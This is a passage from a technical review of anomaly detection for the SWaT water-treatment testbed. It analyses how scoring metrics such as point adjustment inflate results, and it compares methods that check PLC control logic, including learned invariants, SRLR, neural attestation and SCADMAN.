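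Reported scores for principal component analysis vary widely. Its F1 on SWaT is 0.65 in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins*, 0.79 in the GDN results, 0.81 in Ozbek and colleagues' test and 0.83 in Sarfraz and colleagues' test. Some of this spread may come from the number of components each team kept, but the 0.18 difference is about four times the gap between the best and worst neural detectors that Sarfraz and colleagues compared under a single protocol.

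## Scoring a detector by seconds or by attacks

The same alarms on the same recording can give an F1 of 0.02 or 0.96, depending on what researchers count as a detection. They mainly score by seconds, by attacks, or by seconds with a correction called point adjustment.

### What counts as a detection

Point-wise scoring treats every second as a separate test. It needs no further settings, and anyone with the counts of true and false positives and negatives can recompute the score.

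However, point-wise scoring weights each attack by its length. Attack 28 lasted 34,208 seconds and counts 342 times as much as the shortest attack, which lasted 100 seconds, although nothing suggests that it was 342 times as serious. Point-wise scoring also treats every second outside a labelled attack as normal, even if the plant is still recovering. If a detector kept its alarm on throughout attack 21 and the nearly two-hour recovery, about nine-tenths of the flagged seconds would count as false.

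Attack-based scoring counts each attack once, as found or missed. Recall is the share of attacks found, and precision usually depends on how many separate alarms match no attack. Kravchik and Shabtai score their networks this way and also accept alarms for a fixed period after each attack. They consider precision and recall counted by seconds less accurate because attack seconds make up about 12% of the SWaT test data and would be rarer still in a real plant.

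Accepting alarms for a long time after each attack also raises the scores of poor detectors. If researchers accepted them for 15 minutes after each of the 36 attacks, the accepted time would grow from 12% of the test recording to as much as 19%, so more random alarms would count as correct.

Point adjustment still counts seconds, but it changes the detector's output first. If the detector flags any second of an attack, the scorer marks the whole attack as flagged. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) traces the rule to a 2018 paper on monitoring web applications. The rule's rationale is that a single alert during an anomaly is enough for someone to act. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), which still reports the adjusted score beside the point-wise one, adds that one industrial fault often affects many consecutive readings.

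These are good reasons to count an attack once. But point adjustment counts every second of a detected attack as a true positive, while a false alarm counts only for the seconds it lasts. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) gives an example with one long anomaly and two short alarms, only one of which falls inside the anomaly. Adjustment raises the pointwise F1 from 0.17 to 0.95. In the example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

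The adjusted score also doesn't measure detection delay. Koistinen and colleagues' network detected attack 17 only 18 seconds before it ended, but the score would count all 12 minutes of the attack as detected.

### Three useless detectors

SWaT has 54,621 seconds labelled as attack and 395,298 labelled as normal. The scores below for three useless detectors come from arithmetic on these published counts, not from experiments.

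An alarm that is stuck on flags every second. Its recall is 1, and its precision is the share of attack seconds in the recording:

precision = 54,621 / 449,919 = 0.121

F1 = 2 × 0.121 × 1 / (0.121 + 1) = 0.22

Another detector flags only the longest unbroken run of attack labels, which lasts 35,899 seconds, and flags it perfectly:

recall = 35,899 / 54,621 = 0.66

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.66 / (1 + 0.66) = 0.79

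This run covers attacks 27 and 28, so a detector can miss the other 34 of the 36 attacks and still have an F1 of nearly 0.8. After point adjustment, a detector could get the same 0.79 by flagging one second of that run and nothing else in four days.

The last detector flags 1% of seconds at random. On average, it flags 546 attack seconds and 3,953 normal ones, so its precision is 0.121, its recall is 0.01 and its F1 is about 0.02. With point adjustment, the important number is the chance that it misses an attack completely, which is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each second of the attack. That chance is 37% for an attack of 100 seconds, 0.7% for one of 500 seconds and practically zero for attack 28. Nearly all attack seconds are therefore credited. If all of them were:

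precision = 54,621 / (54,621 + 3,953) = 0.93

F1 = 2 × 0.93 × 1 / (0.93 + 1) = 0.965

One or two missed short attacks would lower this to about 0.96.

The table adds two scores. In the attack-based F1, an alarm is false only if it overlaps no attack. The composite F1 combines recall counted by attacks with precision counted by seconds. Sørbø and Ruocco suggest it for cases where one warning per anomaly is enough.

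| Detector | Point-wise F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | Attack-based F1 | Composite F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Flags only the longest run | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Flags 1% of seconds at random | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

A detector whose alarm is stuck on gets a perfect attack-based score because its single four-day alarm overlaps with every attack and so never counts as false. An attack-based score therefore needs a limit on how long alarms last, or a separate figure for the time spent in alarm. The random detector does badly on the same score because its flagged seconds form about 3,900 separate false alarms.

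The composite score is low for all three. But it calculates precision by seconds, so alarms during the plant's recovery still lower a detector's score.

### Random scores against trained detectors

Kim and colleagues confirmed experimentally the problem with point adjustment. They used random numbers as anomaly scores on SWaT, chose the best threshold and averaged five runs. The point-adjusted F1 was 0.969, higher than that of any of the seven published detectors they compared. The best of those, the graph network GDN, scored 0.935.

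Without adjustment, the random score had an F1 of 0.216. An alarm that is always on gets the same F1, because the best threshold for a purely random score flags everything.

Random scores also beat every published detector on three of the four other datasets. The exception was SMD, a set of server recordings whose anomalies last only 90 readings on average, so random flags miss more of them. Point adjustment is especially misleading when attacks are long, as they are in SWaT.

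The adjustment also changes how real detectors rank. On SWaT, THOC, a recurrent detector, has a higher adjusted F1 than USAD, an autoencoder method (0.880 against 0.846), but a much lower point-wise F1 (0.612 against 0.791). Across the seven entries other than the random score, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.2 on SWaT, so the adjusted F1 is a poor guide to the point-wise F1. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.59, which is negative only because it includes the random score.

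Kim and colleagues also tested an untrained LSTM autoencoder. With small random weights, it outputs values close to zero whatever the input, so its error is roughly the size of the input. Its point-wise F1 on SWaT was 0.789, and only two of the seven trained detectors scored higher, GDN (0.81) and USAD (0.791).

These figures are all close to 0.79, the score for flagging only the longest run of attack labels. The untrained network and several of the trained ones probably get most of their score from the same nine-hour pump shutdown, as Inoue and colleagues' LSTM did.

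This comparison is weaker because Kim and colleagues took many of the detectors' scores from earlier papers, which may have prepared the data differently. Sarfraz and colleagues ran nearly all the detectors themselves under one procedure, and their random baseline reached 0.963 after adjustment. They describe that baseline as flagging each reading with a probability of 0.5, but flagging at that rate would give an adjusted F1 of about 0.36. The published figure must come from a threshold that flagged far fewer readings.

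Sarfraz and colleagues also calculated a range-based F1. Its recall is the share of each attack that the detector flagged, averaged over attacks, so a nine-hour attack counts no more than a ten-minute one. Its precision is the share of each alarm that falls within an attack, averaged over alarms. The score goes down slightly when several alarms overlap the same attack.

| Detector on SWaT | Point-adjusted F1 | Point-wise F1 | Range-based F1 |
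|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |
| One graph layer and one LSTM layer | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.532 |
| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
| MERLIN | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |

MERLIN, a published method that searches for unusual stretches of a single signal, shows how misleading the adjusted score can be. Its point-wise F1 is no better than that of an alarm that is always on, but its adjusted F1 is higher than PCA's.

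When attacks count equally, every score in the table except MERLIN's is lower than the point-wise one, and PCA's lead over GDN grows from 0.02 to 0.19. This strengthens the case for comparing new networks with simple methods, but it doesn't establish that PCA is the better detector, because the result depends on how researchers scale the errors before applying the threshold. Sarfraz and colleagues tried up to three scalings for each detector and reported the best. Scaling by the mean and standard deviation gave PCA a point-wise F1 of 0.833 and GDN 0.685. Scaling by the median and interquartile range gave PCA 0.756 and GDN 0.810.

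Sarfraz and colleagues found that the detectors largely catch and miss the same anomalies. They conclude that most anomalies in the usual datasets are either too easy or too hard, with few of intermediate difficulty that would show gradual progress. They also cite Eamonn Keogh, a critic of time-series benchmarks, for the view that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark.

### The same alarms under different scores

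In *SoK*, a systematic review, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) examined how 609 papers published up to 2021 evaluated intrusion detectors for industrial plants. They counted 186 measures, including minor variants. Point-wise measures made up about 90% of uses, and only 16 papers used one of the newer scores designed for time series. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall gave no measure that penalizes false alarms, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have looked perfect.

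They then ran five published detectors on SWaT, together with one that raises an alarm at random half the time:

- TABOR models the process as a set of states with timed transitions between them.
- Seq2SeqNN is a neural network that predicts sequences.
- PASAD looks for changes in the structure of a signal.
- Invariant derives logical rules from normal data.
- SIMPLE only does basic limit checks.

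By accuracy, all five did well, with scores above 0.75. But a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.88.

Seq2SeqNN had by far the lowest point-wise recall (counted by seconds) of the five detectors because it missed the pump shutdown, a single attack that makes up 63% of the attack data. It found most of the other attacks, so a plant operator might well prefer it to a detector that catches the pump shutdown and little else.

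Invariant did best on many of the measures, but when Lamberts and colleagues plotted the alarms over time, they judged it the least usable of the five because it raised so many brief false alarms. A false alarm of a few seconds barely changes a point-wise score, but someone still has to investigate it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, describe a score that accounts for the operator's work in dismissing false flags. It divides the recording into short windows and counts each window with false flags as one false alarm, however many flags it contains, because an operator can dismiss nearby flags together.

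In the SWaT experiment, Invariant scored poorly only on the eTaPR family of scores. eTaPR matches an alarm to an attack only if they overlap enough, and it counts a long alarm for less than its full length. SIMPLE, the most basic of the five detectors, had the highest eTaPR F1 score.

Affiliation scores ranked the detectors in yet another order. They divide the recording into one zone per attack, with boundaries halfway between neighbouring attacks, and measure how close in time the alarms in each zone are to its attack. An alarm that comes slightly early or late therefore still earns credit. This is reasonable for SWaT, whose labels often don't match the visible effects. But random alarms are always fairly close to an attack, so the random detector ranked above both PASAD and TABOR by affiliation F1.

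### Testing the replacements for point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version of point adjustment called PA%K, in which a detector gets credit for the whole attack only if it has flagged more than K% of it. PA%K is the same as ordinary point adjustment when K is 0 and point-wise scoring when K is 100. They recommend reporting the average F1 over all values of K. On SWaT, this average was 0.88 for a trained LSTM autoencoder and 0.41 for random scores.

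A single low K gives less protection against high scores from random flagging. By the same arithmetic as before, a detector that flags 22% of seconds at random would meet a 20% requirement on most SWaT attacks and have an F1 of about 0.55. A high K can be too strict for attacks that take time to have an effect, which may be why Kim and colleagues suggest a large K only where the labels are reliable.

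Yang and colleagues compared more than twenty scores on synthetic data and three sets of single-signal recordings. They checked how clearly each score separated four real detectors from random predictions, and point adjustment was among the weakest.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?* (July 2026), Lyu points out that most evidence for the replacement scores comes from the people who proposed them. Lyu ran a stricter test of eleven replacements, with point-adjusted F1 as a control, on the 250 recordings of the UCR Anomaly Archive. Each recording contains one signal and one anomaly.

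For each recording, Lyu generated 41 anomaly scores without using information about where the anomaly was. Ten were random noise, ten were random walks (signals that drift up and down by chance), ten had a single spike in a random place, ten had regularly spaced spikes, and one was constant. Lyu then ran six real detectors, including PCA, and noted the best result. A scoring method failed on a recording if the generated scores reached at least 90% of that result. Lyu called a scoring method gameable if it failed on at least a quarter of the recordings.

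Lyu took the best of N useless attempts, and N was the crucial variable. The table shows the share of recordings on which each scoring method failed.

| Scoring method | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
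| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

VUS-ROC and VUS-PR adapt the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves to allow some uncertainty about when an anomaly starts and ends.

None of the replacement metrics could be gamed with a single attempt, so they did solve the problem that Kim and colleagues identified. But affiliation F1 could already be gamed by taking the best of three attempts. With the best of 41, it failed more often than point-adjusted F1, which failed on about 76% of recordings.

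The two areas differ because rare anomalies affect them differently. A random score has an AUC of 0.5 on average, but with only one anomaly the AUC varies widely between attempts, and the best of many can reach 0.9. Precision depends on the share of anomalous readings, which is typically 0.34% in these recordings. A random score's area under the precision–recall curve is therefore about 0.01 and varies very little, so picking the best of many attempts hardly raises it.

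Affiliation F1 fails mainly because it is lenient. A single set of random predictions typically scores 0.68. Lyu also shifted a perfect detector's alarms in time, and affiliation F1 stayed high even when the shift was four times the typical length of an anomaly. On SWaT, an alarm shifted that far would often fall in a different attack, since some attacks followed each other within minutes.

Lyu's adversary is artificial because nobody submits a random walk as a detector, but a team that trains a network from ten random starting points and publishes the best run selects results in the same way. Lyu considers this practice common in machine learning but doesn't measure how common it is. The target might also have been too easy to reach if the real detectors were weak. However, Lyu found that they typically scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the recordings where affiliation F1 and the AUC-type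 scores failed.

Across six benchmarks, including five added later, no replacement score was gameable with one attempt. With 41 attempts, scores were only slightly inflated on SMD, where the real detectors were strong, but even VUS-PR, PA%K and range-based F1 became gameable on NAB, a collection of recordings from servers, social media and transport. The order in which the scores failed was more consistent across benchmarks than the size of the failures.

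SWaT was not among Lyu's six benchmarks, but Lyu names it and the water-distribution testbed WADI as the next to test. There are two reasons to expect problems on SWaT. First, attacks fill 12% of its test period, so a random score has an area under the precision–recall curve of about 0.12. NAB has the closest share among Lyu's benchmarks, typically 10%, and was the one where the precision-based scores also failed. Second, one run of labels makes up two-thirds of SWaT's attack seconds, so a random walk that happened to be high in the early hours of 31 December could have a high AUC.

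### What to look for in a published result

The most informative result for SWaT is a list of the 36 attacks with the time of the first alarm for each. Readers can use it to calculate attack-based recall and detection delay, and to see whether the detector found the subtle attacks or only those that pushed a reading out of range. Lamberts and colleagues found that only 48 of the 609 papers reported detection delay. The list should separate alarms during an attack from those during the recovery, and the paper should state how long after an attack an alarm still counts as a detection.

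The reader needs to know both the number of separate false alarms and their total duration. In the worked example, the random detector's false alarms take up only 1% of the time, but they would interrupt an operator about 36 times an hour. Lamberts and colleagues recommend plotting all the alarms over the four days, which shows both their number and their duration.

A paper that reports F1 by seconds should also give the counts of true and false positives and negatives. Readers can calculate precision, recall, accuracy and F1 from those counts, but can't recover the counts from F1 alone. Only 59 of the 609 papers gave them. A second F1 that leaves out attack 28 would show how much of the score depends on that attack.

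The same table should include an always-on alarm, a random score and either an untrained network or the size of the input, all tested on the same data. These baselines' scores change with the split and the share of attacks, so the 0.22 and 0.79 calculated here apply only to the full attack period. For networks, the paper should report the average over several training runs and the number of runs.

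A point-adjusted F1 on its own is not evidence that a detector works. On SWaT, it should be compared with the F1 of about 0.97 that random anomaly scores get under the same adjustment.

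## Detectors that check the controller's logic directly

Detectors trained on process values miss most of the SWaT attacks on valves, pumps and tank levels, the attacks most directly related to the controllers' rules. Some researchers therefore check those rules explicitly. One group of methods monitors the process for sensor and actuator values that should never occur together. Another checks the program, either by comparing the controller's commands with those the original program would have given or by analyzing the program's text.

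The choice between checking the logic and watching only the process matters most when someone has changed the stored program. If the example tank's inlet valve now closes at 650 mm instead of 800 mm, a method that watches only the process has little to detect, although the controller already no longer follows its original rules.

### Invariants written by engineers

A process invariant is a relation between plant variables that always holds in correct operation. A simple one for SWaT's raw-water tank is that the level can change only by the amount of water that enters or leaves:

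new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × constant

The constant converts flow into millimetres of level. In the example tank, the level should rise by 0.5 mm a second while the valve is open and the pump is running. If the reading freezes at 600 mm, a check that keeps a running total will differ from the reading by 10 mm after 20 seconds. Unlike a one-second forecaster's predictions, the running total isn't affected by the frozen readings, because it depends only on the flows.

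Other invariants apply only in a particular state. For example, the inlet valve MV101 should be open when the raw-water level is at its low mark. This rule comes from the controller's program, unlike the water balance, which follows from physics and would hold under any program.

Engineers usually derive invariants by hand from the plant's design. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes how researchers at the SWaT testbed coded such checks into each PLC, which runs them in every cycle along with its normal program. In *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, Adepu and Mathur (2016) coded a single invariant into one controller. They launched three types of stealthy attack from different plant states and also studied a power failure. The experiment led them to warn of difficulties in using such checks in an operating plant.

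An attacker who controls a PLC can also bypass a check inside it, as Adepu, Brasser and colleagues point out in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

### Thousands of rules from five days of data

Writing rules by hand takes time, and the rules usually cover only neighbouring parts of a plant. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) learned rules from recordings instead.

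Their method first turns each second of the log into a list of true statements. Some are actuator states, such as "the valve is open". Others describe how a reading is changing. In the example tank, the level changes by about +0.5 or −0.5 mm a second, so the method would fit a bell curve around each value and label each second as "filling" or "emptying". The rest compare a reading with a critical value, which the method finds from the moments when an actuator switches. If a valve always closes when the level is close to 800 mm, the method takes 800 mm as a critical value and records whether the level is above or below it.

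The method then searches for rules of the form "whenever X is true, Y is true" that held without exception in the training data. "Whenever the valve is open, the level is filling" would be one. A frozen reading breaks this rule for as long as the valve is open, because a change of zero fits neither curve, though noise in a real sensor would make the mismatch less clear.

Feng and colleagues also discarded redundant rules and those that apply too rarely to be trusted. They trained on the first five days of normal operation and used the sixth and seventh to limit false alarms to either 1 in 10,000 seconds or 1 in 1,000 seconds. The stricter limit left 5,805 rules and the looser one 17,737. Checking all 17,737 took 0.05 seconds per reading, fast enough for a log with one reading a second.

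They compared these rules with 38 written by engineers and with an LSTM forecaster, whose threshold they set using the same two limits:

| Detector | Attack seconds flagged | Average share of each attack flagged | False-alarm rate | Attacks counted as found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 engineers' rules | 75.9% | 30.4% | 0.51% | 15 of 36 |
| LSTM, strict limit | 7.3% | 5.9% | 0.04% | 6 of 36 |
| LSTM, looser limit | 62.1% | 10.3% | 0.57% | 9 of 36 |
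| 5,805 learned rules | 70.9% | 29.6% | 0.03% | 15 of 36 |
| 17,737 learned rules | 78.8% | 49.1% | 0.12% | 31 of 36 |

The last column uses a lenient criterion, counting an attack as found if the share of its seconds flagged is more than five times the false-alarm rate. For the largest rule set, four flagged seconds in a ten-minute attack are enough. The average share of each attack flagged is more informative, and it was still almost five times as high for the learned rules as for the LSTM. The rules' false-alarm rate also stayed close to the intended 0.1%, while the LSTM's rose to nearly six times that.

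However, the LSTM was a fairly weak baseline. It raised an alarm whenever the total prediction error in a single second was too large, without the waiting time or per-column scaling that Kravchik and Shabtai found useful.

About 65% of the learned rules connect stages that are not neighbours, something engineers' rules don't do. This may help explain the higher detection rate, but it also makes the rules harder to justify, because a relation that held for five days may be a coincidence of how the plant ran that week. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that there can be many false alarms if the recording covers only part of the plant's normal behaviour.

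One way to remove coincidences is to start from physical knowledge and use the data only as a test. *INVARLLM* (2024) uses a language model to help extract candidate invariants, then checks them statistically for cause and effect. On SWaT, a candidate had to score at least 0.386. One flow-balance relation scored 0.348 until the researchers added the flows in other connected pipes, which raised its score to 0.712. The first version was physically sensible but incomplete, and an engineer could easily make the same mistake.

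Invariants can sometimes reveal a changed program too. Chen and colleagues proposed this use in *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation* (2016) and tested it on a simulator of SWaT in *Learning from mutants* (2018). Their learned invariant detected 85% of 55 attacks, which changed either program code or network data. It worked from sensor traces, so it could detect a changed program only after the change had affected the water.

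### Recovering formulas with SRLR

Zhou and colleagues designed SRLR to approximate the controller's logic without access to its program. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data instead of adjusting the numbers in a formula chosen beforehand.

For SWaT, Zhou and colleagues first divided the 51 columns into six groups, one for each physical process. For an actuator in a group, SRLR looks for a formula f that combines current and slightly earlier sensor readings. The actuator should be on when f is zero or more and off when f is negative.

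A recurrent network generates candidate formulas one symbol at a time. SRLR scores each candidate by how well it reproduces the recorded actuator states, subtracts a penalty for complexity, and trains the network to generate more formulas like the highest-scoring ones. It also leaves out the data points that fit worst, since these are probably noise.

The penalty and the noise filter both matter. In one test, Zhou and colleagues applied a known smoothing formula to SWaT data and added outliers:

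y(t) = 0.8x(t) + 0.16x(t−1) + 0.032x(t−2)

With both features, SRLR recovered coefficients of 0.7985, 0.1628 and 0.0305. Without them, it produced a long formula, with divisions and products, that fitted worse and looked nothing like the original.

Training SRLR on SWaT took 4.08 hours and produced 15 rules that held throughout the normal recording. To detect attacks, SRLR compares each actuator's predicted state with its recorded one. It smooths the differences over time so a pump that switches slightly early doesn't raise an alarm.

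| SRLR on SWaT | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By seconds | 0.833 | 0.982 | 0.723 |
| With point adjustment | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.925 |

Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data. They evidently chose it separately for each row, because the second row has lower precision and point adjustment can't lower precision at a fixed threshold.

SRLR clearly outperformed the nine learned detectors run for comparison, the best of which reached 0.760 when scored second by second. The result is less impressive beside those from outside this experiment. PCA matched SRLR's 0.833 in Sarfraz and colleagues' test, and random scores reach about 0.97 after point adjustment. If SRLR flagged all of attack 28, the long pump shutdown, it flagged only about a quarter of the remaining attack time.

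Part of the score also comes from ordinary limit checks. Zhou and colleagues class 11 of the attacks as unrelated to the control logic. They found that their formulas could not detect these, so they added range rules, such as an alarm when the tank level LIT301 leaves its usual range.

SRLR's rules are easier to inspect than a neural network, but they aren't necessarily the controller's rules. According to one of them, pump P205 should be on when this expression is zero or more, where a prime marks a slightly earlier reading:

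AIT202³ × FIT201 − AIT203 × FIT201′ + AIT203 − 2 × AIT203′

FIT201 measures flow, and AIT202 and AIT203 measure water quality. Engineers wouldn't normally write a pump rule this way, and the programs that Chen and colleagues translated compare readings with fixed high and low thresholds. The formula matches the pump's normal behaviour and exposed an attack that switched the pump off, but it could differ from the real program under conditions missing from the recording.

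Some of the rules describe the physical process rather than the control logic. One links the inlet valve MV101 to the flow sensor FIT101 beside it. Water flows through the open valve whatever program the controller runs, so changing the program would not break this rule.

Zhou and colleagues tested SRLR on changed control logic, but in a simulated power grid. SRLR had an F1 of 0.996 when the controller's settings had changed and 0.982 when the controller was temporarily disabled. A recurrent network trained to predict the controller's output scored 0.929 and 0.886. SRLR's results are strong for a controller that calculates its output from a short equation. Zhou and colleagues say the method does not cover programs with complicated internal states or dozens of branches, and they do not establish how complex a program can be before SRLR stops working.

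### Predicting the controller's next command

If the original program is available, there is no need to infer its rules from recordings. Chen and colleagues used the program for attestation, which means verifying that a device still runs the software it should. Their neural network checks the PLC's behaviour by receiving the same inputs and predicting its commands, and an alarm goes off when the actual commands differ from the predictions. The network can run on a small separate computer, so the PLC needs no modification.

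They began with Python translations of SWaT's six programs, which they had checked against the real controllers. For each program, they changed inputs at random to find which ones could affect the commands. They then fed in random combinations of those inputs, recorded the resulting commands, and trained a small network on up to 90,000 examples. This data came from the programs alone, so they didn't need to run the plant or model the water.

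The network works without memory of earlier seconds because its inputs include the valve's current state and the program's internal variables, which show whether a half-full tank is filling or emptying. A detector that uses only the historian's data has to infer the internal variables from earlier readings.

Accuracy on new examples from the translated programs was 99.3% for the stage 2 controller and 100% for the other five. Chen and colleagues then used four hours of data from the real plant, collected in several runs chosen to cover all its normal states. They compared predictions with the pumps' states one second later and with the valves' states seven to ten seconds later, because a valve takes about eight seconds to move.

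| Controller | Share of predictions that were false alarms |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.09% |
| Stage 2 | 23.9% (0.01% after retraining) |
| Stage 3 | 0.4% |
| Stage 4 | 0.01% |
| Stages 5 and 6 | 0% |

The stage 2 errors all came from one combination of inputs that recurred in the plant data. Adding 100 correctly labelled copies of it to the training set almost eliminated the errors. This was a reasonable fix, but the researchers found the problem only by running the real plant, and four hours is a short test. At one prediction a second, the stage 3 rate would still produce about 14 false alarms an hour.

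The detection of all 120 changed programs follows almost directly from the network's accuracy. For each changed program, Chen and colleagues selected 1,000 input combinations for which its commands differed from the original's, so a network that correctly predicts the original's command must disagree with the changed program. All 120 programs ran as offline translations, and the result doesn't show how long a changed program would run in a plant before such an input occurred.

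Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the network's weights and can add noise to its inputs. With noise of up to 10%, this attacker changed a predicted command in 61% of attempts. But to hide a changed program, the attacker has to change the prediction in one specific way, which succeeded in only 1.6% of attempts.

### Simulating all six controllers together

An attacker who controls what a PLC reports can make its inputs and outputs consistent with each other but false. Adepu and colleagues' SCADMAN system deals with this by checking each PLC against the rest of the plant. If a compromised PLC opens a valve and reports it shut, a flow or level sensor connected to another PLC may detect the extra water.

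SCADMAN merges the programs of all the PLCs into one and combines it with a model of the plant's physics, which includes the water-balance equation. In each cycle, it predicts the next sensor readings from the previous state and compares them with the reported ones. If they agree, it runs the merged program on the readings to determine which commands are acceptable.

Small errors in the physical model could cause false alarms near a switching point, so SCADMAN runs the program for a range of possible readings. If the level could be from 799.3 to 800.5 mm and the valve closes at 800 mm, SCADMAN accepts both "open" and "closed".

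Adepu and colleagues report that SCADMAN detected all 36 SWaT attacks, as well as replay attacks from an earlier study, in which attackers showed operators recorded values. False alarms made up 0.36% of its checks without the range of readings, and fell to zero when the range was used with a tank-level tolerance of 5 mm.

SCADMAN is the only method in this section reported to detect every attack, which is hard to reconcile with the recording, where attack 4 left no visible trace. Slow changes are also harder to detect, because SCADMAN starts each prediction from the last reading it accepted. At one check a second, a frozen level in the example tank would differ from the prediction by only 0.5 mm each time, well inside the 5 mm tolerance. Adepu and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest simulating several cycles at once, though this makes the predictions less precise. They didn't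 measure how long detection took, so the result can't be checked attack by attack.

The approach also needs every controller's source code and at least one uncompromised controller whose readings depend on the compromised ones. It can't identify which controller is at fault. But its computing needs are modest, since a laptop-class processor worked through seven days of data in 51 hours.

### Reading the program as text

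Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Method Considering PLC Control Logic Structure*, apply sequence models to the PLC program itself. They convert the program into Instruction List, a text language for PLCs in which each line contains an operation and the variables it acts on. The model reads the lines in order, predicts the next one, and flags the actual line as anomalous if it differs greatly from the prediction.

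The model takes each line as a list of numbers. Lee and colleagues encode operations and variables separately and join the results, so that the same word can have a different meaning in each position. Using a single shared encoding instead lowered F1 by 0.06 to 0.09.

The test data was a public set of small programs for filling a water tank, unrelated to SWaT. The models were trained on 30 normal programs (714 lines in total) and tested on 30 malicious ones (1,260 lines). An LSTM had an F1 of 0.813, an LSTM autoencoder 0.816 and a Transformer 0.812, so the architecture made almost no difference.

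These scores are calculated per line of code, and anomalous lines are common in the test set. If the malicious programs are the normal ones with extra lines, about 43% of the lines are anomalous, and flagging every line would give an F1 of about 0.60. Lee and colleagues also chose the models' settings by comparing F1 scores but don't mention a separate validation set.

A more serious gap is that every program in Lee and colleagues' test set is malicious, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the model would accept a legitimate update. An operator can already detect any change by comparing the program with a stored copy. Lee and colleagues argue that this comparison raises false alarms after legitimate maintenance, and that a model of normal code could tell harmless changes from malicious ones, which would be its main advantage.

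### Before or after the water responds

The table compares how soon each method could notice two changed control programs for the example tank. One closes the inlet valve at 650 mm instead of 800 mm, and the other never opens it. The entries are deduced from how each method works, because none of these studies ran a changed program on SWaT's real controllers.

| Method | What it needs | Valve closes at 650 mm | Valve never opens |
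|---|---|---|---|
| Water-balance invariant | Level and flow readings | Never | Never |
| Invariant "at the low mark, the valve is open" | Plant design or normal recordings | Never | When the level reaches 500 mm |
| SRLR | Recorded controller inputs and outputs | At 650 mm, if a rule captures the upper mark | At 500 mm, if a rule captures the lower mark |
| Neural attestation | Original program, live inputs and outputs | At 650 mm | At 500 mm |
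| SCADMAN | All original programs, a physical model, reported data | At 650 mm | At 500 mm |
| Program-text model | Normal programs and the one now in the controller | Before the program runs, if the line looks abnormal | Before the program runs, if the line looks abnormal |

An alarm at 500 mm comes more than eight minutes before the level reaches the safety limit. For these two programs, neural attestation and SCADMAN can therefore warn the operator before the process becomes unsafe, even though they react only when the controller gives a wrong command. The water-balance check never raises an alarm, because the level still changes exactly as expected from the flows.

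Only the program-text model could find a change that hasn't yet affected any command. The change in the first program would probably be hard for it to detect, because only one number differs in an otherwise normal-looking line. It would also miss altered firmware that leaves the program text unchanged, but attestation could detect the resulting wrong commands.

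## Training on rule-made labels and running on a controller

Engineers can also use process invariants to label training data. Joshi and colleagues did this for Ti-iLSTM (May 2026), a small LSTM designed to run on the controller. Its F1 on SWaT is about 0.98, but this measures how closely the network agrees with three hand-written rules, not how many of the recorded attacks it would detect.

### Three rules in place of attack labels

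The rules concern the raw-water tank in stage 1. A row of the log counts as anomalous if at least one of these is true:

- Pump P101 is on, but the level reading LIT101 stays almost constant for a short period (the pump rule).
- The inlet valve MV101 is open, but the flow reading FIT101 is close to zero (the valve rule).
- An actuator such as P101 switches on or off, but the sensor associated with it, such as LIT101, hardly changes (the freeze rule).

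Small tolerances keep sensor noise and short delays from breaking a rule, though Joshi and colleagues don't give their values.

Rule-made labels are practical because few plants have recordings of attacks, but most have engineers who could write rules like these. The labels depend on what the equipment and the water are doing, which avoids a weakness of the 2015 labels. Those are based on when the attacks started and stopped, so they count the long recovery after an attack as normal.

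In the example tank, the loose valve disc breaks the valve rule as soon as the valve opens and no water flows. A frozen level sensor breaks the pump rule because the level reading doesn't change while the pump is running. But a changed program that closes the valve at 650 mm instead of 800 mm breaks none of the rules, and neither does an override that holds the valve open above 800 mm. In both cases, the flow still matches the valve position and the level reading keeps changing.

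All three rules describe how readings respond to actuators. None tests whether the controller gave the right command, although Joshi and colleagues call the resulting anomalies "logic-level". Data from a changed control program is labelled anomalous only if the change disturbs one of these physical relations.

The rules may also flag correct operation. If water enters the tank as fast as the pump removes it, the level stays constant with the pump on. If P101 stops while the inlet valve is shut, the level should stop moving, and the freeze rule could flag this as a frozen sensor.

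The rules name only four devices, all in stage 1. A false pressure reading in stage 5 leaves the label at "normal" unless it affects the raw-water tank, so a network that learned these labels perfectly could miss most of the attacks in the 2015 recording. Joshi and colleagues don't test the network on those attacks. They use the July 2019 release, which covers three normal hours and one hour with six attacks, and don't score the network against that release's attack labels either.

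### Ten inputs and 16 units

Joshi and colleagues reduced SWaT's 51 columns to ten inputs in three steps. They first dropped one column from each pair with a correlation stronger than 0.9, which left about 20. For each of these they calculated a variance inflation factor:

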